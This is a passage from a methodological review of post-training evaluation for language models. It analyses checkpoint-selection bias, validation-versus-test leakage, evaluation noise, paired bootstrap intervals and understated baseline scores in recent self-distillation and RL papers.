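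The choice between best and final scores matters most for tool use. In Adhinarta and colleagues' runs, SDPO's final tool-use score was 53.5%, below the untrained model's 57.9%. Its best scores in the other two papers were 68.5% and 65.7%. A method that peaks early and then declines gains more from best-score reporting than one that improves steadily. If SDPO's tool-use score in the 200-step study had been 65.7%, its five-task average would have been 68.5%, ahead of GRPO's final 67.0%. But GRPO's best scores would probably also have been a little higher than its final ones.

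These explanations don't account for why Hübotter and colleagues' five-hour results differ from Li and colleagues'. Both groups used the same main settings and reported best scores, yet SDPO led by 1.7 points in the first paper and trailed by 1.4 in the second. The first group used four GH200 GPUs and the second used eight H20s, so they may have run different numbers of steps in five hours. Biology accounts for more than two-fifths of the 3.1-point difference between the papers. GRPO scored 59.9% on biology in the first paper and 68.1% in the second, a gap of about four correct answers on a test of only 50 questions.

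## Choosing configurations and checkpoints on validation data

A sweep produces dozens of runs, each with many saved checkpoints, but the results table reports only one model per method. Most people pick the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates the model's performance, because the highest of many scores tends to be raised partly by chance. Choosing the model on a separate validation set removes this bias, but papers on self-distillation are inconsistent about using one.

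### How far the best score overstates the truth

Suppose $n$ candidates are equally good, each with a true accuracy of $\mu$, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Candidate $i$ then scores $s_i=\mu+\sigma z_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest score belongs to the candidate with the largest draw, so

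$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i s_i\big]=\mu+\sigma\,m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\;n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The density of the largest draw is $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws can be the one at $z$ and the other $n-1$ must fall below it. The bias is therefore $\sigma m_n$, the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws.

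| Candidates | Expected maximum $m_n$ | Bias with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 4.6 |
| 240 | 2.81 | 5.6 |

Suppose a paper trains a baseline with one configuration and a new method with 12, scores 20 checkpoints per run, and reports the best score for each method. Even if every checkpoint has the same true accuracy, selection raises the baseline's reported score by about 3.7 points. It raises the new method's score by about 5.6 points, because that score is the best of 240, so the new method appears to be 1.9 points better. The untrained model, which researchers usually score only once, appears to be 5.6 points worse than the new method.

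The first few candidates cause most of the bias. Cutting the number of candidates from 240 to 60 removes only one point of it, so running fewer experiments does little to reduce the bias.

Noise of 2 points is realistic for these papers. If a model answers each of $N$ questions $k$ times, the standard deviation of its average score from random sampling alone is at most $0.5/\sqrt{Nk}$. The Biology test set used by Hübotter et al. and Li et al. has 50 questions, so with 16 answers per question the limit is 1.8 points. For Chemistry, with 210 questions, it is 0.9 points. The LiveCodeBench evaluation has 131 problems with four answers each, so its limit is 2.2 points. Sampling more answers reduces this noise, but selection would still favour a checkpoint that happens to do well on those 50 biology questions, even if it would do no better than other checkpoints on a different 50.

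Selection is still worth doing when the candidates really differ. Suppose their true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$. The expected lead of the best score over the average candidate then splits into two parts:

$$m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=\underbrace{m_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real improvement}}+\underbrace{m_n\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

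When the true scores of 12 candidates and the validation noise both have a standard deviation of 2 points ($\tau=\sigma=2$), the winner's validation score is on average 4.6 points above the candidates' mean. Only 2.3 of those points reflect a real difference, so the winner's expected lead on a fresh set of problems is 2.3 points.

### Correlated checkpoints

Two checkpoints saved ten steps apart are nearly the same model, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each draw is a sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

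$$z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i.$$

The shared part $c$, such as the effect of an unusually easy test set, raises or lowers all scores together and doesn't affect which candidate comes first. The bias falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. With $\rho=0.75$ it halves, so the gains in the example become 1.9 and 2.8 points and the false advantage shrinks to 0.9.

In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide which genomics analysis tools another model should receive. One baseline was DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They report its best result from a sweep, but across three settings and seven checkpoints the DPO model almost never chose a tool. Its score of 39.33% was almost the same as the 39.28% the second model achieved without tools. Because the candidate models were nearly identical, picking the best one gave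 DPO almost no benefit.

Correlation can also make a comparison less fair. Checkpoints from one run share random effects that other runs do not, for instance from early rollouts that pushed training in a useful direction. Suppose again that the noise is 2 points and $\rho=0.75$, but only between checkpoints of the same run. Selection then adds about 1.9 points to the baseline, which has a single run, and about 4.8 to the new method, which can choose among 12 independent runs. Both gains are smaller than with independent checkpoints, but the new method's false advantage grows from 1.9 points to about 3.

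Giving both methods the same number of runs and checkpoints doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias is proportional to the noise. Picking the best of 20 independent checkpoints adds 5.6 points to the score of a method with 3 points of noise, but only 1.9 points if the noise is 1 point. Self-distillation may well be the noisier method on some tasks. In Adhinarta and colleagues' tool-use runs, the standard deviation of final scores across seeds was 4.5 points for SDPO and 0.7 for GRPO.

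### Peak scores for SDPO and SRPO

For science and tool use, the SDPO and SRPO papers both report the highest avg@16 that a run reached within a time budget. Hübotter and colleagues also chose SDPO's hyperparameters by accuracy within the first five hours. They call this "validation" accuracy, but they describe splitting the questions only into training and test sets.

Li and colleagues used the same split, taken from the SDPO repository, and list its sizes. Biology's 500 questions are divided into 450 for training and 50 for testing, which leaves none for a separate validation set. The other four tasks have no separate validation set either. They chose hyperparameters using the same accuracy that they report in the results table. The "validation" questions used to choose the configuration and the best checkpoint in each run were therefore almost certainly the test questions.

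Choosing the best configuration probably biased the main SDPO table only a little, because Hübotter and colleagues chose by an average over ten results (five tasks with two base models). If each result has independent noise of 2 points, the average has noise of only 0.63 points. Picking the best of SDPO's eight configurations would then add 0.9 points to its score from noise alone, and picking the best of GRPO's four would add 0.65. This 0.25-point difference is too small to explain SDPO's 1.7-point lead on Qwen3-8B. The version of the table with separate tuning for each task chooses configurations without this averaging, so the same noise would add 2.8 points for SDPO and 2.1 for GRPO.

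Averaging doesn't reduce the bias from choosing checkpoints in the same way, because each run's checkpoint is chosen at that run's own maximum, so the average of the five scores is as inflated as the scores themselves. Choosing one step for all five tasks by their average score would reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt5$. In the example with 20 independent checkpoints, the bias would fall from 3.7 points to 1.7.

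SDPO's coding result does not have this problem. Hübotter and colleagues compare the methods at step 80, and they also give each method's average accuracy over the whole run up to that step. SDPO averages 43.8% and GRPO 38.2%. An average over all checkpoints involves no selection, so the 5.6-point lead can't come from picking a lucky one. (The coding runs have a different weakness, since the test problems were also training problems.)

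Another drawback of a best-so-far score is that it can never go down. Li and colleagues' training curves show SDPO collapsing on Chemistry and getting much worse on tool use, yet its reported average for Qwen3-8B is the same after ten hours as after five. With Qwen3-4B, its scores on Biology, Materials and tool use are identical after one, five and ten hours, so each run had peaked within the first hour. Someone who trained for ten hours and kept the last checkpoint would get a much worse model than the table suggests. To get the peak accuracy, a user has to know exactly when to stop, and that takes a validation set.

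Selection could have inflated SRPO's lead less than the size of the table might suggest. If anything, the leak in choosing configurations helped the baselines, whose settings came from the SDPO paper. SRPO's steps were faster, so its ten-hour runs contained about a fifth more steps than GRPO's, but a fifth more checkpoints would raise the expected maximum score by less than a tenth of the noise.

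### Selection in the MIT study

Adhinarta and colleagues used two rules to choose which checkpoints to report. For SDPO, they report scores at fixed steps, which are 80 and 200 on coding and 200 on the other tasks. For OPSD and its baselines, they report the checkpoint with the best average over the three mathematics competitions, which are also the test benchmarks.

The scores were averaged over four seeds before the best checkpoint was chosen, which reduces the bias from choosing. The three competitions have 90 problems in total, and 12 answers to each give a sampling error of at most 1.5 points for one model and 0.76 for the mean of four. Choosing the best of five independent checkpoints would then raise the score by up to 0.9 points, which is enough to matter for the smallest gains. With thinking mode on, the best OPSD variant beat the untrained Qwen3-4B by 0.8 points, and it was chosen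 from six variants as well as several checkpoints. The 7.4-point gain on Qwen3-1.7B is far too large for this selection to explain.

Selection bias affects the study's main argument less than its comparisons with the untrained model. For the main argument, Adhinarta and colleagues compare teachers that see the correct reference solution, a solution to another problem, or no solution at all. Every variant went through the same selection, so the biases should nearly cancel. The untrained model had only one candidate, so its score has no selection bias to offset that of the trained models.

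Adhinarta and colleagues chose a separate checkpoint for each evaluation mode, so someone who uses one checkpoint may not get both reported scores. With a thinking teacher that saw no solution, Qwen3-8B scored 65.3% with thinking on and 44.6% with thinking off. The recorded answer lengths imply that the second score comes from step 200 and the first from an earlier step, so no single model in the study is known to have both.

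Taking the best checkpoint for each competition raised the gain on Qwen3-4B from 0.2 points to 2.4 in Zhao and colleagues' original OPSD results. Part of the difference may be real, since performance changes during training, but one can't tell from the table how much is luck.

| Experiments | Checkpoint reported | Data behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO, science and tool use | Highest score within 1 or 5 hours | Test questions |
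| SDPO, coding | Step 80 | Fixed step |
| SRPO | Highest score within 1, 5 or 10 hours | Test questions |
| MIT study, SDPO | Steps 80 and 200 | Fixed steps |
| MIT study, OPSD | Best average over three competitions | Test problems |
| STEPS and its baselines | Best validation score | Held-out OpenThoughts problems |

To compare a new run with a published peak score, a reproducer has to compute the new run's peak over the same time budget and with a similar number of evaluations. The write-up should report that score, labeled as a peak, beside the score selected on validation data.

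### What the STEPS rule covers

Wang and colleagues followed the strictest rule of the four groups. They chose checkpoints only by mean@16 on held-out OpenThoughts problems, so their benchmark results are free of the checkpoint bias described above.

They are less clear about how they chose configurations, because they do not say which score they used to pick each baseline's "best" setting from their grid. This hardly matters for SDPO and SRPO. Choosing those settings by benchmark accuracy would have raised the two methods' published scores above their true results, so selection bias cannot explain failures this large.

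Test scores may have influenced the design of STEPS, although they never influenced the choice of checkpoint. The paper compares four limits on the share of tokens that receive distillation, using average benchmark scores on Qwen3-1.7B. The 25% limit, which the paper uses throughout, scored highest at 60.16%, and the others scored between 56.68% and 58.20%. The paper also rejects distillation on every token, partly because it lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, one of the five test benchmarks. Wang and colleagues may have chosen 25% before they ran the comparison, but if they hadn't, test scores influenced that choice.

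A similar doubt applies to STEPS's headline gain over GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which was 2.76 points (95% interval 0.41 to 4.91). The interval doesn't account for Wang and colleagues having tested five versions in the main training mode, with different KL directions and different models to mark the important passages. If they had picked the headline version for its test score, a rough correction for five attempts would widen the interval to include zero, with a lower end of about −0.2. However, all five versions scored above GRPO, which selecting the best one wouldn't explain.

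### When validation picks a damaged model

Selecting checkpoints on validation data can still produce poor choices. Wang and colleagues selected the SDPO checkpoint from step 35 and the SRPO checkpoint from step 65, which scored 14.9 and 8.9 points below the untrained Qwen3-8B, respectively, on the test benchmarks. In an appendix, they describe step 65 as the onset of SRPO's collapse.

Bad luck on the validation set is not a sufficient explanation. The selected steps in the paper are all multiples of five, so a 300-step run probably had about 60 candidates. With noise of 2 points, the best of 60 would look 4.6 points too good, which is much less than 14.9 points.

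The rule picks the best of each run's "evaluated checkpoints", and Wang and colleagues do not say whether these included step 0, so the untrained model may not have been a candidate. If it had the highest validation score, including it would have prevented the whole loss. But validation accuracy probably rose during the first 35 steps, because the rule would have picked step 5 or 10 if SDPO had only lowered validation accuracy from the start. This explanation remains possible, since accuracy could have dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. The untrained model's validation score would show whether this explanation is right.

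A difference in token limits between validation and test could also make the rule choose wrongly. The test runs allowed 38,912 tokens per answer, but the paper does not give the limit for validation. Training with SDPO made answers shorter, which would be an advantage under a tight limit. Suppose the untrained model finishes 70% of its answers within the limit and gets 90% of those right, for a score of 63%. The trained model finishes 95% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 71%. The trained model scores higher on validation, but if both models could finish every answer and their accuracy stayed the same, it would score 75% and the untrained model 90%.

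This effect requires a validation token limit well below the test limit. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, averaged 18,264 tokens per answer on competition problems, so a limit of 8,192 would cut off many answers. If validation used the training limit of 32,768 tokens, the effect would be small.

The third possibility is that the validation problems were unlike the test problems. The table gives the selected checkpoints' change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

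| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | SDPO, step 35 | SRPO, step 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.80 | −1.67 | −0.32 |
| AMC 2023 | 95.94 | −4.53 | −2.82 |
| AIME 2024 | 76.25 | −23.75 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.50 | −26.25 | −13.33 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 58.27 | −18.37 | −20.96 |

Among the mathematics benchmarks, both methods did more damage on those that were harder for the untrained model. The damage at step 35 would barely have shown on a validation set as easy as MATH-500. A small improvement in some other respect, such as fewer unfinished answers, could then have made the damaged checkpoint look best.

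The averaging method also matters, because averaging by benchmark gives the 30 problems of AIME 2025 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. SDPO's loss on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets is 17.2 points when averaged by benchmark, but 4.2 points when averaged over all 560 problems. A validation score that weights every problem equally could therefore hide a large loss on a few hard ones.

The validation set contained only mathematics, but GPQA-Diamond contains science questions. GPQA-Diamond accounts for nearly half of SRPO's average loss and a quarter of SDPO's.

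Given the pattern in the table, the main cause is most likely a mismatch in difficulty and subject, although a short validation limit would also hurt most on hard problems with long solutions. Validation scores did eventually reflect damage, since SDPO's and SRPO's later fell by 18 to 19 points, but they may have done so too late. Measuring the validation accuracy of the untrained model and the step-35 checkpoint with the test's decoding settings, first on all validation problems and then on only the hardest, would separate the explanations.

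The selected GRPO checkpoints came from stable runs but scored 0.2 points below the untrained Qwen3-8B and 1.0 point below the untrained Qwen3-1.7B. So even without self-distillation, a high validation score on OpenThoughts was a poor predictor of improvement on these benchmarks.

### Choosing a model for a different domain

Image-recognition researchers ran into the same problem years earlier in domain generalization, where a model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Many papers proposed special training algorithms for this and reported gains over ordinary training.

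In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test system, DomainBed, and compared domain generalization algorithms on seven datasets with the same search budget for each. No algorithm outperformed ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had often failed to specify how they chose their models, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model.

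DomainBed includes three such rules, and each has a counterpart in post-training.

| Rule in DomainBed | Counterpart in post-training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validate on held-out data from the training domains | Choose by accuracy on held-out OpenThoughts problems | May miss damage in the target domain |
| Leave out one training domain at a time and validate on it | Train on three sciences, validate on the fourth, and rotate | Multiplies the number of runs |
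| Validate on data from the target domain | Set aside some problems from the target benchmark | The result no longer measures performance on an unseen domain |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last rule an oracle, because a real user may have no data from the target domain. They limited its use by training every model for a fixed number of steps and scoring only the final checkpoint. Reporting the peak score on a test benchmark is a looser version of this oracle, because there is no limit on how many test scores are compared, and the same problems are used for both selection and the reported score.

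Validating only within the training domain is especially risky for methods that improve accuracy there while reducing it elsewhere, because the validation score won't show the decline. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on chemistry questions, its chemistry accuracy rose from 41.3% to 77.7%, but its tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 30.6%.

Liu and colleagues split their data more carefully in their genomics study. They trained on 2,002 questions from one collection and selected the GRPO baseline's checkpoint on 492 development questions from another, GenomeQA. They then tested on 3,590 different GenomeQA questions and on two further benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. The development questions come from the target domain for the first test but not for the other two, so choosing a checkpoint for those two is harder.

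A few dozen target problems are enough to avoid the worst mistakes. The 30 problems of an older AIME, with 16 answers each, give a score with a sampling error of at most 2.3 points. That is too coarse to rank two good checkpoints, but a loss of 24 points like SDPO's on AIME 2024 would be obvious. The model may have seen older problems before, which would raise its scores, so the change from the untrained model is more useful than the score itself. A sensible rule is to choose by the large validation set and reject any checkpoint that scores clearly below the untrained model on the small one.

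### A selection procedure

1. **Fix the splits before the first run.** The validation problems come out of the training part, and the test set stays untouched. For the Biology task, this could mean 400 questions for training, 50 for validation and the original 50 for testing. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of a split. If the model is meant for another domain, a small check set should resemble that domain.

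2. **Include step 0.** The untrained model goes through the same evaluation program as every checkpoint and competes with them. If it wins, the result of the sweep is that training didn't help, and the reproducer should report that.

3. **Match the decoding.** Validation and test need the same prompt template, thinking mode, temperature, answer limit and grader. If the full answer limit is too expensive at every checkpoint, a cheaper setting can narrow the field, but the final choice needs the full one. It also helps to log the share of unfinished answers.

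4. **Select once, by a written rule.** The rule should name the score, the weight of each task and what happens in a tie, for which the earlier checkpoint is a reasonable choice. The baseline gets as many configurations and checkpoints as the new method. Scoring the top five candidates again with fresh answers removes most of the sampling luck from the final choice, at little cost.

5. **Retrain with new seeds.** The winning run may owe its place to a lucky seed, so it should not count as evidence for the method. The reproducer trains the chosen configuration again, and the baseline's too, and takes the checkpoint from each new run by a rule fixed in advance. This can be the same step number or the same validation rule.

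6. **Test once.** All the retrained models and the untrained one go through the test benchmark together, and all of their scores go into the report. If the test contradicts the validation result, as it did for SDPO in the STEPS study, the contradiction is a finding. Going back to pick another checkpoint would turn the test set into a second validation set, and the new choice would need new test problems.

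## Judging whether a result has been reproduced

After the final test, the reproducer has to compare the scores of the untrained model, the baseline and the new method with the published ones. Checking only the new method's score isn't enough, because a different grader or answer limit can shift every score by several points, and a method can beat a weak baseline without improving the model.

### What to compare

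The comparison should cover the untrained model's score, the baseline's score, the size and direction of the gain, and the uncertainty of that gain. Checking the untrained model's score takes the least compute. It involves no training, so if the score differs from the published one by more than chance, the two groups are measuring different things.

It also shows what a gain over the baseline means. Let $U$, $B$ and $M$ be the scores of the untrained model, the baseline and the new method. Then

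$$M-B=(M-U)-(B-U),$$

so a baseline that damages the model adds to the new method's lead. In Wang and colleagues' STEPS experiments, GRPO ended below the untrained model at both Qwen3 sizes. The table gives differences in the five-benchmark average, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Lead over GRPO | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, STEPS on key passages | +2.76 | +2.56 |
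| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | | −1.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STEPS on mistakes | +2.43 | +1.39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, STEPS on key passages | +0.73 | −0.31 |

The last version beats GRPO but leaves the model slightly worse than before training. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO raised the average of the four mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 points but lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions by 4.4 points. About a third of STEPS's 2.76-point lead comes from avoiding that drop.

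### Three sources of chance

A score changes when the model samples new answers, when the test contains different problems, and when someone trains the model again with another random seed. For $R$ training runs of one configuration, tested on $N$ problems with $k$ answers each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prob}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ans}}^2}{NkR}.$$

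Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem, $\sigma_{\text{prob}}$ is the standard deviation of $p$ across problems and $\sigma_{\text{ans}}^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. The formula assumes that the same problems are hard in every run.

Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the last term. The 95% interval given earlier for the untrained Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 is about 25 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 6.5 points. With 16 answers to each of the 30 problems, answer sampling contributes about 1.1 points and the choice of problems about 6.4, so even 100 answers per problem would hardly narrow the interval.

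The choice of problems matters unless the claim is only that one model scores higher on these 30 problems. People usually care about the broader claim that the model is better at competition mathematics.

| Error bar | New answers | Other problems | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over repeated evaluations of one checkpoint | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Resampling the problems, one checkpoint per method | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
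| Spread over training runs, same test problems | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Resampling both problems and training runs | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Papers use "seed" for both training runs and repeated evaluations, so "ten seeds" in a caption can mean ten trained models or one model tested ten times. The number after the ± sign can be the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of their average, which for ten runs is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

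Training seeds are the expensive part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ between two methods, each method needs roughly

$$R\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points and a gain of 3, that is seven runs each, or about eight after allowing for the fact that the standard deviation is itself an estimate. Few papers in this literature come close.

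*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much a small gain can depend on the seed. It compares two GRPO runs on programming problems that differed only in their training seed. With a small language model as judge, pass@32 on 421 problems rose by 0.48 points in one run (two more problems solved) and 1.43 in the other (six more). With a larger judge, it rose by 0.71 points in both (three more). The model already scored above 95% with both judges before GRPO, so there was little room to show an improvement.

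### Paired intervals

When two methods face the same problems, an unusually hard test lowers both scores. The difference between them is therefore more certain than either score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(M-B)=\mathrm{Var}(M)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M,B).$$

A paired bootstrap first computes the difference between the methods on each problem. It then draws problems at random with replacement and averages their differences, repeating this step thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms a 95% confidence interval for the average difference between the methods.

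Overlapping error bars are weak evidence that two methods perform alike. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions to compare STEPS with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. STEPS scored 81.51% (interval 77.57 to 85.45) and GRPO 78.75% (74.67 to 82.83), so the intervals overlap heavily. If the scores were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about −2.9 to +8.4 points. The paired interval for the 2.76-point lead is 0.41 to 4.91, which excludes zero. It is less than half as wide because the errors of the two scores have a correlation of about 0.84.

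In that version of STEPS, a stronger outside model marks the key passages. When the model in training marks them itself, the lead over GRPO is 1.90 points, with an interval from −0.25 to 3.75, so Wang and colleagues do not claim a significant gain for this version. Only the outside annotator's interval excludes zero, but this does not show that the outside annotator is better. The two versions differ by 0.86 points, and no interval has been published for that difference.

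Both intervals treat the checkpoints as fixed, so they account for variation from the choice of problems but not from training STEPS and GRPO again. If retraining varied each method's average with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the interval for the 2.76-point lead would reach zero. That much variation is plausible, since Hübotter and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.3 points over three seeds on LiveCodeBench, though that is one benchmark rather than an average of five.

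### Retesting published reasoning models

The largest study of evaluation noise in this field covers released models, most of them trained for mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500, with one answer per problem in each run. Scores for one model varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. These maximums are probably the gaps between the worst and best runs. They are reported as standard deviations, but if answers are independent, a score on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or 9.1 points.

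They then changed one part of the evaluation at a time.

| Change | Largest difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five tried | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation package, two tried | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Chance explains part of these differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest ten-run averages from five identical clusters would differ by 3.7 points on average. The 8-point spread between clusters is about twice that, so hardware and its software probably affect the results. The comparison of evaluation packages used three runs per model and showed no difference for the other model it included, so the 4.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

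For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated all models with the same software package on rented A100 GPUs, with ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. Seven of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, to improve its accuracy. The table shows their gains over that starting model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The standard errors were calculated from the published standard deviations and cover only the variation from answer sampling.

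| Model | AIME 2024 gain (standard error) | AIME 2025 gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 (2.9) | +0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | +3.3 (2.4) | +1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these did not appear in the re-evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR brought robust gains. This slightly understates the result for FastCuRL, whose gains exceed two standard errors on both years of AIME. Their opening figure compares the new models' averages with the spread of single runs of the starting model. That comparison is fair for a paper that reports one run, but too strict for a ten-run average. The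 evidence for STILL-3 is weaker, because most of its gain disappears on AIME 2025. A gain only on the older competition could also mean that the model had seen those problems before.

Reinforcement learning worked better on models with little previous post-training. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, while its starting model scored 64.3%, with standard deviations of 0.5 or less. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues got these results by testing released weights, without retraining the models. These results can show that a published score was lucky or depended on the evaluation, but not whether the training recipe would work again.

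For small benchmarks, they recommend running at least ten evaluations, using the model's own chat template and a generous token limit, and publishing the outputs. They also recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, which requires validation problems to avoid the selection bias described earlier.

### Understated starting scores

If a paper's evaluation handles the untrained model badly, any training that fixes the problem appears to improve reasoning. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, covers seven widely discussed papers. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with a reference score, either Qwen's official figure or one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the untrained model scored much lower than the reference, and in quite a few, the trained model also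 scored below the untrained model's reference score.

The audit compared published numbers and did not score the models again. Suppose a better evaluation raises the untrained model's score by $c_U$ and the trained model's by $c_T$. Then

$$\text{corrected gain}=\text{reported gain}-c_U+c_T.$$

The audit supplies $c_U$ and in effect assumes that $c_T$ is zero. If the better evaluation raised both models' scores by the same amount, the reported gain would be right even though both reported scores were too low. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that some of Qwen's figures come from prompts with worked examples, so comparing them with the scores of a trained model tested without such examples is not fully fair.

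**Spurious Rewards** (2025) reported that reinforcement learning improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the rewards are meaningless. On MATH-500, random rewards added 21.4 points, rewards for format alone added 16.4, and correct rewards added 28.8. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from that higher score, with $c_T=0$, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards, 1 for format and 14 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards falls from about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards to less than half. The 7.4-point difference between the two stays the same because it doesn't depend on the starting score.

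In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team agrees that different prompts lead papers to report different starting scores, but says its results hold across several prompts. The team also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This supports the team's view that the model responds to irrelevant changes. It also supports the audit, because changing the prompt without any training raised the score nearly as much as random rewards did.

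*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 74.0%, using the checkpoint that scored highest on that benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model without this training at 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. From that baseline, the gain would be about 22 points instead of 38.

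This case also gives some evidence about $c_T$. The one-example team measured the instruction-tuned version of the same model at 73.4%, close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' 74.7%. Their evaluation therefore scored the untrained model about 16 points too low, but the instruction-tuned model, which could already present an answer, only about 1 point too low. If the model trained on one example resembles the instruction-tuned one in this respect, $c_T$ is small and the audit's correction is roughly right.

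The team itself found a smaller problem. Their training software saved checkpoints as 32-bit numbers, but the starting score came from the 16-bit model they had downloaded. When they saved the untrained model with the same software, it scored 39.6%, so 3.6 of the 38 points probably come from the file format or from chance.

The paper's more surprising claim still holds, since training on one example did almost as well as training on the full set of 7,500 problems, which reached 75.4% under the same evaluation. The audit makes this result easier to explain, because much of the gain may come from learning to finish and format answers, which one problem could be enough to teach.

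### Scoring the same answers twice

Researchers can measure the missing term $c_T$ by saving both models' answers and scoring them again. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models, each a starting model and its version after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science. Lyu first scored their text with answer extractors from public code, which are programs that find the final answer. Several of them look first, or only, inside a LaTeX box. Lyu then scored the same text with an extractor that also accepts plain statements such as "the answer is B".

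Training appeared to add 22.5 points on average with the public extractors, but only 4.0 with Lyu's more flexible extractor. Pooled over 46 comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from format (95% interval 77% to 87%). Among the answers that the flexible extractor could read, the starting models boxed 27% and the trained models boxed 58%. When language models read a sample of the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, the estimated share of the gain that came from format was 77%.

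These figures don't correct published scores, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. The share of the gain that came from format also varies between models, and for one 32-billion-parameter pair it was almost zero. Format also explained almost none of the gain on MATH-500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where both members of a pair boxed at least 96% of their readable answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, compared with 86% with a plain prompt.

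Sometimes the choice of scorer makes little difference. Fetanat applied five scorers to the same mathematics answers and found gains of 28 to 33 points. The scorers differed by at most 1.1 points on any trained model. But agreement between scorers is useful only if the scorers work. An audit found that the study's code scorer never called the test function for one benchmark and never ran the tests for another, and Fetanat withdrew the trained-model results that depended on it. A reproducer can catch this kind of fault by submitting a few deliberately wrong programs and checking that they fail.

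### Five factuality methods

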